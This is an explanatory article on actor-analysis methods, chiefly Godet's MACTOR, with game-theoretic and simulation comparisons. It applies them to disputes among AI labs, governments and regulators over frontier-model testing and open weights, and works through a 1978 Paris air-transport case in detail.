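# Mapping alliances, leverage and conflict among AI labs, states and regulators

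## The parties to the dispute and three ways to model them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains them. Labs, governments, standards bodies and campaign groups disagree about how society should control this work. By autumn 2026 most of them accepted that some rules were coming, and they disagreed mainly about which rules to adopt, how strict they should be, and who should have authority over them. Actor analysis is a family of methods for describing such disputes. An analyst lists the parties, records what each wants and can do to the others, and works out who is likely to side with whom.

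### The parties and what divides them

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is an example of a frontier developer. Its main American rivals include OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Governments and their regulators make binding law at the state as well as the national level. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

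Standards bodies write technical rules and tests, which companies follow voluntarily or because a law refers to them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three labs wanted a standards body of their own, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

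Civil-society groups have no power to make rules and work mostly through publicity, research and lobbying. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

These parties disagree on four questions. The first is whether outsiders must test a new model before the public can use it, and whether a bad result can stop the launch. The second is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can catch up. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the published positions of five companies and judged pacing the most consequential disagreement among them. The third is the open release of model weights, the learned numbers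 that make a model work. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The fourth is who writes the rules, with candidates including American states, the federal government, an industry body and an international organisation.

### What actor analysis asks

An actor is an organisation or group that has its own aims and can affect the outcome of a dispute. The word is narrower than "stakeholder", which also covers people who are affected by a decision but cannot change it. An objective is a stated outcome that an actor can favour, oppose or be neutral about, such as "every frontier model passes an outside test before release". *Policy Analysis of Multi-Actor Systems* (Enserink, Bots and colleagues, 2022), a textbook from Delft University of Technology, separates objectives from interests. Interests are broad and fairly stable, like a company's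 interest in profit, and objectives make them specific enough to measure in a particular situation.

Leverage is an actor's ability to make another actor's aims easier or harder to reach. The textbook traces it to resources such as money, legal authority, information, skilled people and public legitimacy. By its rule, one actor depends heavily on another when the other holds a very important resource with few substitutes. A regulator that wants to test frontier models depends on the labs in this way, since few people outside them know how the newest models work. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff. That would help the regulator but leave it dependent on the companies it watches.

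Resources also give an actor the power to obstruct. Enserink and colleagues call an actor critical if the party whose problem is under study cannot succeed without its help or against its resistance, and they sort opponents by whether they are critical and whether they care enough to act. A critical opponent who cares is a "biting dog", one who does not yet care is a "sleeping dog", and a committed opponent with little power is a "barking dog". A campaign group with a large online following and few other resources might belong in the last group, though it may prove more powerful than the analyst expected. The textbook warns that such labels can be self-fulfilling, because people treated as opponents may start to behave like opponents, and that a focus on power can lead analysts to overlook weak but affected groups.

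Deciding who counts as one actor is difficult, and "the US government" is a poor choice for a single entry. Axios' July 2026 column *Behind the Curtain* described an administration that championed deregulation in public while its officials admitted in private that a wholly hands-off approach could not be sustained. Enserink and colleagues advise listing units of an organisation separately when they have distinct objectives and responsibilities. They suggest including ten to twenty actors, since a shorter list may omit someone important and a longer one loses focus.

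### Where the method came from

The management side of this history is the best documented. Slinger's *Spanning the Gap* credits the economic sense of "stakeholder" to Marion Doscher, a staff writer at the Stanford Research Institute, whose planning service used the idea in a 1963 report for business subscribers. The word deliberately contrasted with "stockholder", since a company had to consider more people than its owners. *Advancing project stakeholder analysis by standing on the shoulders of giants* reports that in the 1970s the systems theorist Russell Ackoff proposed a way of analysing stakeholders as parts of one system. R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book on strategic management made the stakeholder idea standard in business schools.

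Policy analysts brought in a second tradition, operations research, which applies mathematical models to practical decisions. Hermans and Thissen (2009) reviewed the available methods in *Actor analysis methods and their use for public policy analysts* and found a recurring trade-off between analytic quality and practical usability.

The third source is the French field of *la prospective*, or strategic foresight, which studies possible futures to guide present decisions. According to the French foresight organisation Futuribles, the philosopher Gaston Berger revived the word in a 1957 article. Michel Godet, who became professor of industrial foresight at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris in 1982, developed MACTOR (Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations), which serves as the main example of actor-objective analysis. In *Structural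 Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues explain that foresight teams already filled in large tables of what each actor wanted and could do to the others, but lacked a systematic way to draw conclusions from them. They outlined a remedy in 1985. Many colleagues thought the remedy should come from game theory. Godet's group agreed that this was a promising path but did not follow it rigorously, and advised anyone who did to keep the tools simple enough for users to understand.

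### One small dispute, modelled three ways

Suppose a lab, its rival and a regulator are deciding whether testing before release should be compulsory. All the numbers below are invented.

In **actor-objective analysis**, the analyst first scores each actor's position on each objective, here on MACTOR's scale from −4 (strongly opposed) to +4 (strongly in favour).

| | Outside test before every release | Government may block a release |
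|---|---|---|
| Lab | +3 | −2 |
| Rival | −1 | −3 |
| Regulator | +3 | +4 |

The lab sides with the regulator on testing and with the rival on blocking. A second table records how much each actor can influence each of the others, and the analyst uses it to give each actor a weight, with 1 as the average. On the power to block, the raw scores add up to −1, a narrow balance against. If the regulator's weight is 1.5 and each company's is 0.75, the weighted total is +2.25, a balance in favour. The method uses stated positions and judgements of influence to map likely allies and opponents on each objective and to give a rough idea of which side has more influence. It does not forecast what anyone will do.

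**Game theory** starts from payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values an outcome. The analyst needs one for every player and every combination of choices. In this example, each company either tests its next model or skips the test. Testing takes time, so a company that skips while the other tests gets to market first. Each cell lists the lab's payoff first.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
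|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The lab does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. Both skipping is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

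If the regulator moves first, it can fine any company that skips the test. A fine of 2, or any fine above 1, makes testing the better choice in every case. If the regulator values each tested model at 2 and enforcement lowers its payoff by 1, it gets 3 by imposing the rule and 0 by doing nothing, so it imposes the rule. Both companies then get 3 instead of 2. A lab can therefore have good reason to lobby for a rule that binds it while skipping the same test as long as the test is voluntary. A table of stated positions would not explain that combination.

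The rival gains from the rule too, but the first table lists it as mildly opposed. Perhaps the analyst misread its position, or the payoffs leave out one of its concerns, such as that testing will lead to blocking. The results also depend heavily on the payoffs chosen. If the reward for skipping alone falls from 4 to 2.5, the game without a fine has two equilibria, one where both companies test and one where neither does. The payoffs alone do not determine which one the companies will reach.

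In an **agent-based simulation**, agents, usually many of them, follow decision rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their interaction. The inputs are the rules and a starting point, so the model doesn't need a best reply or a full set of payoffs. For example, each of two companies might release one model a quarter and copy the other's previous decision on whether to test. An untested model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a public incident, and after the second incident the regulator makes testing compulsory.

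If both companies begin by testing, they go on testing and the regulator never acts. If neither does, compulsory testing arrives after about ten quarters on average. If only one tests at the start, the two swap roles every quarter, so one untested model comes out each quarter and the average wait is twenty quarters. In this last case, the rule arrives within eighteen months in about one run in nine, and has still not arrived after ten years in about one in twelve. The model therefore produces a range of histories with rough frequencies. Anyone can check these odds by hand for two companies, but fifty companies with less tidy rules would require a computer.

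The three approaches need different data. Public statements give a first estimate of actors' positions, but companies seldom publish their payoffs, and the rules by which they decide are even harder to observe. That favours actor-objective analysis as a starting point, although it does not show what any actor will choose. The methods also overlap. In their survey of actor methods, Enserink and colleagues list two kinds of game model alongside stakeholder analysis, and they suggest thinking through a coalition as a game of move and counter-move once the map is drawn.

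### Why one map is rarely enough

Each objective needs its own score because allies on one are often opponents on another. In the summer before the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios found that all three wanted outside testing before models reach the public, but they disagreed over who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews at first, and Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Two months later the three companies were discussing a joint testing body, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety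 pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN, traced those talks to Hassabis's essay. Anthropic may well want both the agency and the industry body, and only separate scores can record that.

In the dispute over open-weight models, a missing signature was weak evidence of opposition. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open-weight models, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI later added its name, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By 28 July Anthropic had also come out against blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A model that scored all three labs as opponents because they had not signed would have been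 out of date within days.

Two parties can agree on one issue and oppose each other on another. Enserink and colleagues give the example of New York City's drinking water, which comes from rural watersheds upstate. Many of the parties there may want clean water, but they can disagree once the objective becomes less farming in a particular part of the watershed. Arcade and colleagues found that scheduled and charter airlines in Paris agreed on aircraft specifications and noise rules but disagreed on traffic rights and package flights. They argue that a coherent strategy cannot involve fighting an actor on one issue while counting on its support on another. The AI labs do something close to that when they compete for customers while drafting common standards. Subtracting the airlines' two disagreements from their two agreements gives zero, the same score as for two actors with no shared concerns,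 so MACTOR keeps agreements and disagreements in separate tables.

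## How an actor-objective analysis is calculated

Arcade and colleagues explain MACTOR with a case from their own consulting work, air transport around Paris in 1978, looking ahead to 1990. They reduced it to six actors and five objectives for teaching. A fuller study for the Paris Airport Authority in 1990 had twelve actors and more than thirty objectives. The scores below come from Godet's manual *De la anticipación a la acción* (1993), which has an earlier version of the example. Applying the later formulas to these scores gives the power coefficients that Arcade and colleagues report.

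The method has six stages. The analysts describe the actors, list the objectives in dispute, record who favours and who opposes each one, note how strongly each actor feels, weigh the actors' power, and turn the results into questions about the future.

### From a strategy table to positions

The first stage is to fill in a table with the actors along both sides, a format that foresight teams already used. Each diagonal cell holds one actor's aims, problems and means. The other cells hold what the row actor can do to the column actor, though many stay empty. In the extract that Godet prints, the aircraft manufacturers press the airlines to buy new models and use the threat of job losses to get money from the state. The state presses the national airlines to buy the Mercure and the Airbus, and offers financial help if they do.

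In stage two the group reads the table for "battlefields", the issues on which the actors confront one another, and words each as one or more objectives. The Paris example keeps five:

- impose the manufacturers' aircraft specifications on the airlines and the airport;
- defend and increase the national manufacturers' market share;
- keep the existing allocation of traffic rights, the permissions to fly particular routes;
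- develop package flights;
- tighten the rules on aircraft noise.

Stage three of MACTOR fills in the position matrix (MAO). An actor gets +1 for an objective it favours, −1 for one it opposes and 0 if it is neutral. Stage four replaces these values with signed strengths, giving a second matrix, 2MAO. The table shows 2MAO, and the signs of its entries give MAO.

| | Aircraft specifications | National market share | Keep traffic rights | Package flights | Noise rules |
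|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | +2 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Scheduled airlines | −2 | 0 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Charter airlines | −1 | 0 | −3 | +3 | −2 |
| State | 0 | +3 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Paris Airport Authority | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Residents' associations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The manufacturers favour noise rules because strict standards would push old aircraft out of service and create demand for new ones. The state sides with the residents because they are also voters. The airport wants more flights into Paris, so it supports the charter companies against the scheduled airlines on both traffic rights and package flights.

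The analyst then compares the actors two at a time. Mathematically this means multiplying the matrix of signs by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. For a single pair it means multiplying their two signs on each objective. A product of +1 marks agreement, whether both actors are for the objective or both against it, and a product of −1 marks disagreement. MACTOR adds up the two kinds separately:

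CAA(i,j) = number of objectives k where MAO(i,k) × MAO(j,k) = +1

DAA(i,j) = number of objectives k where MAO(i,k) × MAO(j,k) = −1

For the scheduled and charter airlines, the five products are +1, 0, −1, −1 and +1, which makes two convergences and two divergences. The airport and the charter airlines agree on four objectives and disagree on none. The airport and the state agree on none and disagree on two, traffic rights and noise.

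### How strongly each actor feels

Godet's manual defines the numbers on the −4 to +4 scale. A 4 means the objective puts the actor's existence at stake, a 3 means it affects the actor's mission, a 2 means it affects the success of the actor's projects, and a 1 means it has a limited effect on day-to-day operations. No actor in the Paris example scores above 3.

For each objective on which two actors agree, the analyst takes the average of their two strengths, ignoring the signs, and adds these averages together. The same sum over the objectives on which they disagree gives the valued divergence:

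2CAA(i,j) = sum, over the objectives where i and j agree, of ½ × (|2MAO(i,k)| + |2MAO(j,k)|)

2DAA(i,j) = the same sum over the objectives where they disagree

The scheduled and charter airlines agree on aircraft specifications, where their strengths are 2 and 1, and on noise, where they are 3 and 2. The averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so the valued convergence is 4. They disagree on traffic rights (3 and 3) and package flights (1 and 3), where the averages are 3 and 2, for a total of 5. The simple count showed two agreements and two disagreements, so including the strengths shifts the result slightly towards conflict. Arcade and colleagues noted this as the only visible change at this stage.

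Arcade and colleagues say that, judging by positions alone, the airport's natural first move is to court the charter companies. They add that an actor also needs some means of acting against an opponent, directly or through another actor. Stage five includes those means in the analysis.

### Influence, direct and through others

Each row of the influence matrix (MID) shows how strongly one actor can influence each of the others. Arcade and colleagues describe a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong), though the Paris scores run only from 0 to 3.

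| | Manuf. | Sched. | Charter | State | Airport | Resid. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Scheduled airlines | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Charter airlines | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| State | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Paris Airport Authority | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Residents' associations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

An actor can also work through a third party. MACTOR values each such route at its weaker link, because strong influence over an intermediary is of little use if the intermediary has little influence over the target. It then adds all the routes to the direct score:

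MIDI(i,j) = MID(i,j) + sum over k of min( MID(i,k), MID(k,j) )

The manufacturers have no direct influence on the airport, so their score starts at 0. Indirect influence through the scheduled airlines adds min(1,1) = 1, through the charter companies another 1, through the state min(3,3) = 3, and through the residents min(2,2) = 2, for a total of 7. Similarly, the airport's direct influence on the state scores only 1, but indirect influence adds 5.

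Godet's 1993 version calculated indirect influence by multiplying the direct matrix by itself, so a route's value was the product of its two links. Roubelat (1993), in *La prospective*, gives the same rule. By that calculation, the manufacturers' indirect influence on the airport is 1 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 15. A route through two strong links counts for nine times as much as a route through two weak ones under the 1993 rule, but only three times as much under the later rule.

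### The power coefficient

The next step turns the influence matrix into one number for each actor. Two totals come first. M(i) is the influence that an actor exerts, the sum of its row in MIDI, and D(i) is its dependence, the sum of its column. Both leave out the actor's own diagonal cell, MIDI(i,i), which holds the influence that comes back to it through others. Residents lobby the state, for instance, and the state has some influence over residents. The coefficient is:

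r(i) = [ (M(i) − MIDI(i,i)) ÷ sum of all M ] × [ M(i) ÷ (M(i) + D(i)) ]

The left factor measures an actor's influence over others, minus the diagonal, which Arcade and colleagues call "feedback loops". The right factor lowers the score of an actor that depends heavily on others. The analyst then divides each r by the average r, so the six coefficients add up to six.

The formula subtracts the diagonal even though M already excludes it, which penalises an actor whose influence partly returns to it. Applied to the influence table above, the formula gives all six Paris coefficients to two decimals, which confirms that they were calculated this way. Without the second subtraction, the manufacturers would score 1.18 instead of 1.26 and the scheduled airlines 0.98 instead of 0.93.

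For the residents' associations, M is 31, D is 26 and the diagonal cell is 5. The M values sum to 180. The left-hand factor is (31 − 5) ÷ 180 = 0.144, the right-hand factor is 31 ÷ (31 + 26) = 0.544, and their product is 0.0786. Dividing this by the six-actor average of 0.0695 gives the residents a coefficient of 1.13.

| | Influence M | Dependence D | Diagonal cell | Coefficient | Godet's 1993 coefficient |
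|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 39 | 31 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Manufacturers | 31 | 22 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Residents' associations | 31 | 26 | 5 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Scheduled airlines | 31 | 33 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Paris Airport Authority | 27 | 29 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Charter airlines | 21 | 39 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The 1993 coefficients use only the multiplied matrix, without adding the direct scores or subtracting the diagonal. The actors rank in the same order in both versions.

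Arcade and colleagues drew attention to the residents, who are joint fourth in direct influence but joint second in total influence, level with the manufacturers and the scheduled airlines at 31. Their strength comes largely from their influence on the state, which is scored at 3, the highest value in the table. Routes through the state supply 11 of their 24 points of indirect influence. The charter companies rank last on every measure, with little influence over others and more dependence than any other actor.

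### What the weights changed

To finish stage five, the analyst multiplies each actor's row of strengths by its coefficient. The resulting matrix is 3MAO:

3MAO(i,k) = r*(i) × 2MAO(i,k), where r* is the coefficient after dividing by the average

Weighting changes the scheduled airlines' −3 on noise to −2.79 and the residents' +3 to +3.39. The weights matter most for the noise objective. The six unweighted strengths add up to −2, a balance against tighter rules, but the weighted total is +0.64, a balance in favour. Scoring the scheduled airlines' opposition at −4 instead of −3 would bring the weighted total back below zero.

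The analyst then repeats the pairwise sums with the weighted numbers. For the scheduled and charter airlines, the convergence is ½(1.86 + 0.45) + ½(2.79 + 0.90) = 3.0 and the divergence is ½(2.79 + 1.35) + ½(0.93 + 1.35) = 3.2.

From these results, Arcade and colleagues recommend that the state support the manufacturers and strengthen noise standards. They advise the airport to rely mainly on the scheduled airlines to put pressure on the state, and to tone down its support for charter flights. The positions alone had pointed to the opposite opening move. The weighted table does not lead to this advice by itself, because it still gives the airport a convergence of 5.0 and no divergence with the charter companies, compared with 3.6 of each with the scheduled airlines. Averaging two actors' weighted strengths partly hides the weakness of one of them. They reached their recommendation by considering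 the coefficients, 0.93 against 0.45, alongside the table and using their judgement.

Some of their commentary also overstates the results. They write that the state's convergence with the manufacturers at first appeared comparable to its convergence with the residents and later looked twice as important, but the first count was already two objectives to one. They also describe the conflict between scheduled airlines and manufacturers as twice as significant as the charter companies' conflicts with either, though the weighted figures are 4.2 against 2.6 and 3.2. Elsewhere they concede that including strengths and power did not greatly change the first analysis, and that nobody should expect definitive recommendations from such a simplified example.

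In stage six the analysts turn the results into hypotheses about trends, events and breaks that might change the balance of power, such as whether the state will loosen traffic rights. Experts estimate how likely each hypothesis is, and the analysts build scenarios from combinations of hypotheses. The six-actor example ends before this step.

### Did events up to 1990 bear the analysis out?

Arcade and colleagues argue that an old example is especially useful because readers can compare its conjectures with what happened. In their view, the airport of 1978 had almost no interest in allying itself too openly with the charter companies, the weakest actors in the system. They were therefore not surprised that in December 1989, during a worldwide boom in air travel, the magazine *Aviation Internationale* described Europe's charter companies as "on their last legs".

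Probably nobody made that prediction with MACTOR in 1978. The air transport studies date mostly from the 1970s, but Godet's group did not outline the method until 1985. Somebody must therefore have assigned the scores, or at least put them into this form, years after the situation they describe, perhaps knowing how the charter companies had fared. A scorer who knows that an actor declined may well unintentionally give it a lower influence score.

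The strategy table behind the scores raises a similar worry, since the English account describes it as "redrawn from memory". The Spanish edition, however, prints an extract credited to a book that Godet published in 1977 and says it is included as a reminder. Both phrases probably come from the French *pour mémoire* ("for the record"), so the English wording may be a mistranslation. If so, part of the table does predate the events. But the extract shows only manufacturers, airlines and the state, and it treats the airlines as one actor, so it doesn't show how the analysts of the 1970s rated the charter companies, which the claim about 1990 depends on.

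Even with a genuine 1978 score, the test would be weak. A power coefficient describes how far an actor can press its aims on others, not its commercial health. A charter company might fail because of fuel prices or low-cost rivals, even if neither the state nor the scheduled airlines acted against it. The test also covers just one outcome. The weighted totals imply a majority for keeping the existing traffic rights (+2.5) and a narrow one for tighter noise rules, but neither result is compared with what happened.

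The charter companies rank last under both versions of the coefficient and under a simpler measure that Godet suggests, which subtracts the influence an actor receives from the influence it exerts. The ranking is therefore the same under all three formulas, but the scores behind it could still be wrong. A fair test would need an analysis finished and dated before the events. According to Arcade and colleagues, such analyses exist, but clients almost always keep them confidential, as with a later MACTOR study of air transport up to 2010.

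### Arithmetic on judgements

MACTOR's scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A 3 for "affects its mission" is more than a 1 for "affects day-to-day operations", but nobody has shown that it is three times as much. Averaging the scores assumes equal steps. Strengths of 3 and 1 have the same average as 2 and 2, although an alliance between a strongly committed party and a weakly committed one may behave quite differently from an alliance between two moderately committed parties.

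Godet warns in his manual that arbitrary scores from 0 to 10 lead to meaningless calculations, because nobody knows what the original numbers represent. The warning appears in the chapter on structural analysis, a related technique that scores the influence of variables on one another. The objection still applies to a scale of 0 to 4, although it has fewer steps and Godet describes each in words. Replacing products with minimums helps only in part. Choosing the weaker of two links requires only that the scores be in order, but adding several minimums together still assumes that the steps between scores are equal.

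In the Paris data, replacing every 3 in the influence table with a 4 would change no ranking within the table, and the six actors would keep the same order of power. But the scheduled airlines' coefficient would fall from 0.93 to 0.84, and the residents' would rise from 1.13 to 1.22. An analyst can put some trust in the order of the actors in this case, but much less in the second decimal. Close totals, such as the +0.64 on noise, call for particular caution.

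The consultant Jean-Claude Cohen used such a scale in his chapter of *L'analyse des systèmes d'acteurs* (Bernoux, Bion and colleagues, 2001), a report for a French public agency for urban planning and transport. He kept only the values 0, 1, 2 and 4, which leaves a wide gap below 4, the value for a threat to an actor's existence. He also multiplied two actors' strengths instead of averaging them, which gives more weight to shared commitment. A pair with strengths 4 and 1 and a pair with 3 and 2 both average 2.5, but their products are 4 and 6. For the scheduled and charter airlines in Paris, multiplication would give a convergence of 8 and a divergence of 12, instead of the 4 and 5 that averaging gives. Both rules are defensible, and the data can't show which is right.

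Cohen wanted to limit the complexity of calculations on data that are often subjective. He accepted that analysts could test how much small changes in the scores affect the results, but his main criterion was whether decision-makers could follow the calculation. Rees and MacDonell (2017) note in *Data gathering for actor analyses* that the MACTOR software accepts only whole numbers, so a team that averages several people's answers has to round the averages first, which adds further imprecision.

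The volume of output can make matters worse. In *Le jeu d'acteurs des alicaments par la méthode Mactor*, a student's report on a group exercise about foods with health claims, Djedjik (2003) observes that two input tables yield more than a dozen tables and graphs, and warns users not to be seduced by them. Roubelat, a co-author of the method's English account, used the computing joke "garbage in, gospel out" to describe the same danger.

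Arcade and colleagues concede part of the criticism in their reply. They agree that the raw data remain subjective, and they regard the group discussion that produces them as the main part of the work. They say only that another choice of scale might have produced clearer contrasts. On structural analysis, they argue that the pattern of who influences whom matters more than the exact strength of each link, and that finer measurement soon takes more effort than it is worth. The same could be said of MACTOR. This is a good defence of using the method to organise a discussion and bring out disagreements, but it gives no reason to treat the calculated figures as measurements.

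### Who counts as an actor, and what counts as an objective

The results also depend on how the analyst divides the parties into actors. Arcade and colleagues ask whether the airlines should be one actor or several, and note that the state includes both the civil aviation directorate and the finance ministry. They recommend ten to twenty actors, as do Enserink and colleagues.

In the Paris example, a single entry for airlines would have removed the sharpest conflict in the data. The scheduled companies score +3 on keeping traffic rights and the charter companies −3, so the combined actor might well have appeared neutral. Splitting an actor in two usually gives its camp more combined weight in the totals, because the coefficients always add up to the number of actors. It also adds another indirect route between every existing pair of actors. Even with six actors, indirect routes account for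 nearly three quarters of all the influence in the Paris matrix.

Objectives raise the same difficulty. Godet lists three for the traffic-rights issue (keep the allocation, deregulate in part, deregulate fully), but the worked example uses only the first. Including all three would increase the count of divergences between the scheduled and charter airlines, even though no new dispute had arisen. For large cases, with about fifteen actors and forty objectives, Arcade and colleagues recommend studying each battlefield separately. That limits the double counting, but the analyst then has to combine the separate analyses.

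A more basic simplification is that each actor has one coefficient for all objectives. Cohen tells his readers to score influence without reference to the project under study. MACTOR therefore gives the French state the same 1.38 on noise standards as on the number of people who wanted a package holiday, though it presumably had more power over the standards, which it could write itself.

The influence formula also adds up separate routes as if each actor always worked alone, so it leaves out the combined influence of two actors who could sway a third only by acting together. *A new approach to MACTOR considering interaction effects* (2024), by researchers at Istanbul Technical University, proposes correcting this with the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores in which a pair can count for more or less than the sum of its members. The correction seems to address the right problem, but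 analysts would then also have to judge the joint influence of each pair, and there are 15 pairs among six actors and 190 among twenty.

### Time, and the road through game theory

The matrices describe one moment. The formulas don't model how actors change position in response to each other's moves, or how alliances build up over several years. Arcade and colleagues deal with change in stage six and the scenarios that follow it, and they advise organisations that monitor their surroundings to update their analysis periodically. An analyst can therefore compare two MACTOR tables from different dates, but has to look outside the method to explain how one situation turned into the other.

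Game theory deals directly with moves and replies, and Godet's manual cites a 1989 argument by Jacques Lesourne for applying it to the information in strategy tables. Godet's group held back because it wanted simple tools. Cohen hesitates for more specific reasons. Payoffs are hard to define in economic disputes and much harder when the stakes are political or social. There are often several plausible measures, which can lead to different strategies. The calculations also become far more complex with more than two players. Cohen adds that most methods for analysing actors, including MACTOR, assume that actors behave rationally, which they rarely do in practice.

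Arcade and colleagues suggest that MACTOR could provide a first sketch of the field before a finer study with game theory. They write that a system the influence matrix shows to be static but unstable might indicate an equilibrium. They offer this as a line of research and give no procedure for it. An analyst would still have to estimate the payoffs, which the matrices do not contain.

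## Published applications and evaluations of actor analysis

MACTOR has spread slowly in the academic literature, although Godet expected it to spread quickly because it was simple and dealt with a common problem. Rees and MacDonell listed ten peer-reviewed studies in their 2017 article, the latest from 2013.

| Country or region | Subject | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| France | Aviation | Experts |
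| France | Agriculture and food | Workshop |
| Romania | Education | Content analysis |
| Egypt | Economic development | Workshops and questionnaires |
| Azores | Government | Groups and a workshop |
| Mexico | Fish farming | Experts |
| Peru | Telecommunications | Experts |
| Europe | Telecommunications | Experts and literature |
| Hungary | Education | Interviews and experts |
| Taiwan | Energy | Experts and questionnaires |

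In six of the ten applications, MACTOR was one step in a larger foresight, scenario or industry study. Six of the teams also relied at least partly on experts, but an expert who scores a dozen organisations has to guess what most of them want. Godet defends the use of experts by arguing that a well-informed expert's view probably matches what the actor will do. That may be reasonable for a regulator with a long public record, but it is harder to accept for a company that hides its plans.

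The list of published applications may be short because the data are sensitive. Based on reported software downloads, Rees and MacDonell think people use MACTOR more often than the literature suggests, though a download is weak evidence of a completed analysis.

### Asking the actors themselves

Rees and MacDonell studied the future of New Zealand's health workforce, a field full of rivalry between professions. They wanted answers from the actors themselves, who had little time for workshops, so they held interviews instead. They sent 51 invitations and completed 34 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. They explained in advance how they would protect confidentiality and replaced names with codes, but one actor still refused to take part because of confidentiality concerns. They also still needed a sector expert to fill out the data for one group.

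The Hungarian team in the list had found that unstructured interviews did not easily produce the information MACTOR requires. Rees and MacDonell therefore used a fixed guide with five stages. The interviewer confirmed the actor's aims and means, identified its objectives, recorded its position on each, asked what it did to pursue them, and asked about its influence over others. A form printed with MACTOR's scales let the interviewer turn answers into numbers during the conversation.

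The researchers then merged the 34 sets of answers into seven actors. Eleven interviews came from representative bodies, such as unions and professional associations, five from health providers, four each from education providers, professional bodies and regulators, and three each from consumers and government. For each objective, the majority decided whether the group was for or against. If the count was tied, the researchers went back to what people had said, and if the disagreement persisted, they took it as a sign that the group might need redefining. Members of a group disagreed about whether they were for or against an objective in only 12 of 224 cases, and the researchers resolved all of them. Some respondents had favoured an objective but disliked the process for reaching it, a distinction that a questionnaire could easily have missed.

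Rees and MacDonell took the median score for the strength of a position, and used the mode or the mean when the median was not a whole number. They handled influence scores similarly. In their worked example, three health providers and three government respondents contributed to one cell, which gives some protection against actors who exaggerate their own power.

Treating sign and strength separately can make stronger opposition increase a group's recorded support. Suppose an analyst used these rules to merge five AI labs into one actor, and the labs scored a testing requirement at +1, +1, +3, −4 and −4. The majority is in favour and the median strength is 3, so the group is recorded at +3, although its two most committed members are opposed. If those two had scored −1 instead, the group would have been recorded at +1. Rereading the interviews should catch such a case, and Rees and MacDonell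 recommend reviewing the context during merging. They also keep the individual records, so an analyst can regroup the respondents later, for example by profession.

The article describes how the data were collected but omits the resulting map of alliances. It shows that direct interviews are feasible, at least in a small country where two-thirds of the people invited agree to talk. Godet argues that confidentiality can even help, because people speak more freely about their rivals and the analyst can check one account against another. This works only if actors later behave as they told the interviewer they would.

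### A conflict map with little conflict

*Actor strategy and prospective approaches* (Assontia Djoudji, 2023) applies actor analysis to aid-funded development projects in Cameroon. The study drew on interviews at nine projects and institutions between August 2021 and January 2022, and sorted about fifty people into eleven groups. These included the state as regulator, donors, project coordinators, suppliers, beneficiaries and opponents of the projects. It used a convenience sample, limited to institutions willing to give their time.

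Power coefficients were well above average for the technical team leaders (1.55), the technical assistants (1.51), the donors (1.50) and the state (1.41). Beneficiaries scored 0.39 and opponents 0.37. This ranking is plausible, since the top groups control money and approvals, though it would surprise few people familiar with foreign aid.

The Cameroonian position matrix shows surprisingly little disagreement. It scores eleven groups on seventeen objectives, and only eight of the 187 scores are negative, none stronger than −2. Even the opponents oppose just four objectives, each at −1. Assontia Djoudji remarks on this, yet blames the projects' mixed results on the actors' conflicting aims and power relations. The wording of the objectives probably explains much of the agreement. They include improving the flow of information and ensuring decent living conditions, which hardly anyone would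 oppose in an interview. As with clean water in New York, broad aims like these hide disagreement. In AI policy, an objective such as "make AI safe" would have the same effect.

Only four scores in the whole table reach 4, the top of the scale. Two of them are the state's and the donors' scores on the objective of formalising the clientelist nature of aid. Few officials would state that position in public. Confidential interviews may have drawn out unusually frank answers, or the analyst may have inferred the position from behaviour, and the scores alone don't show which.

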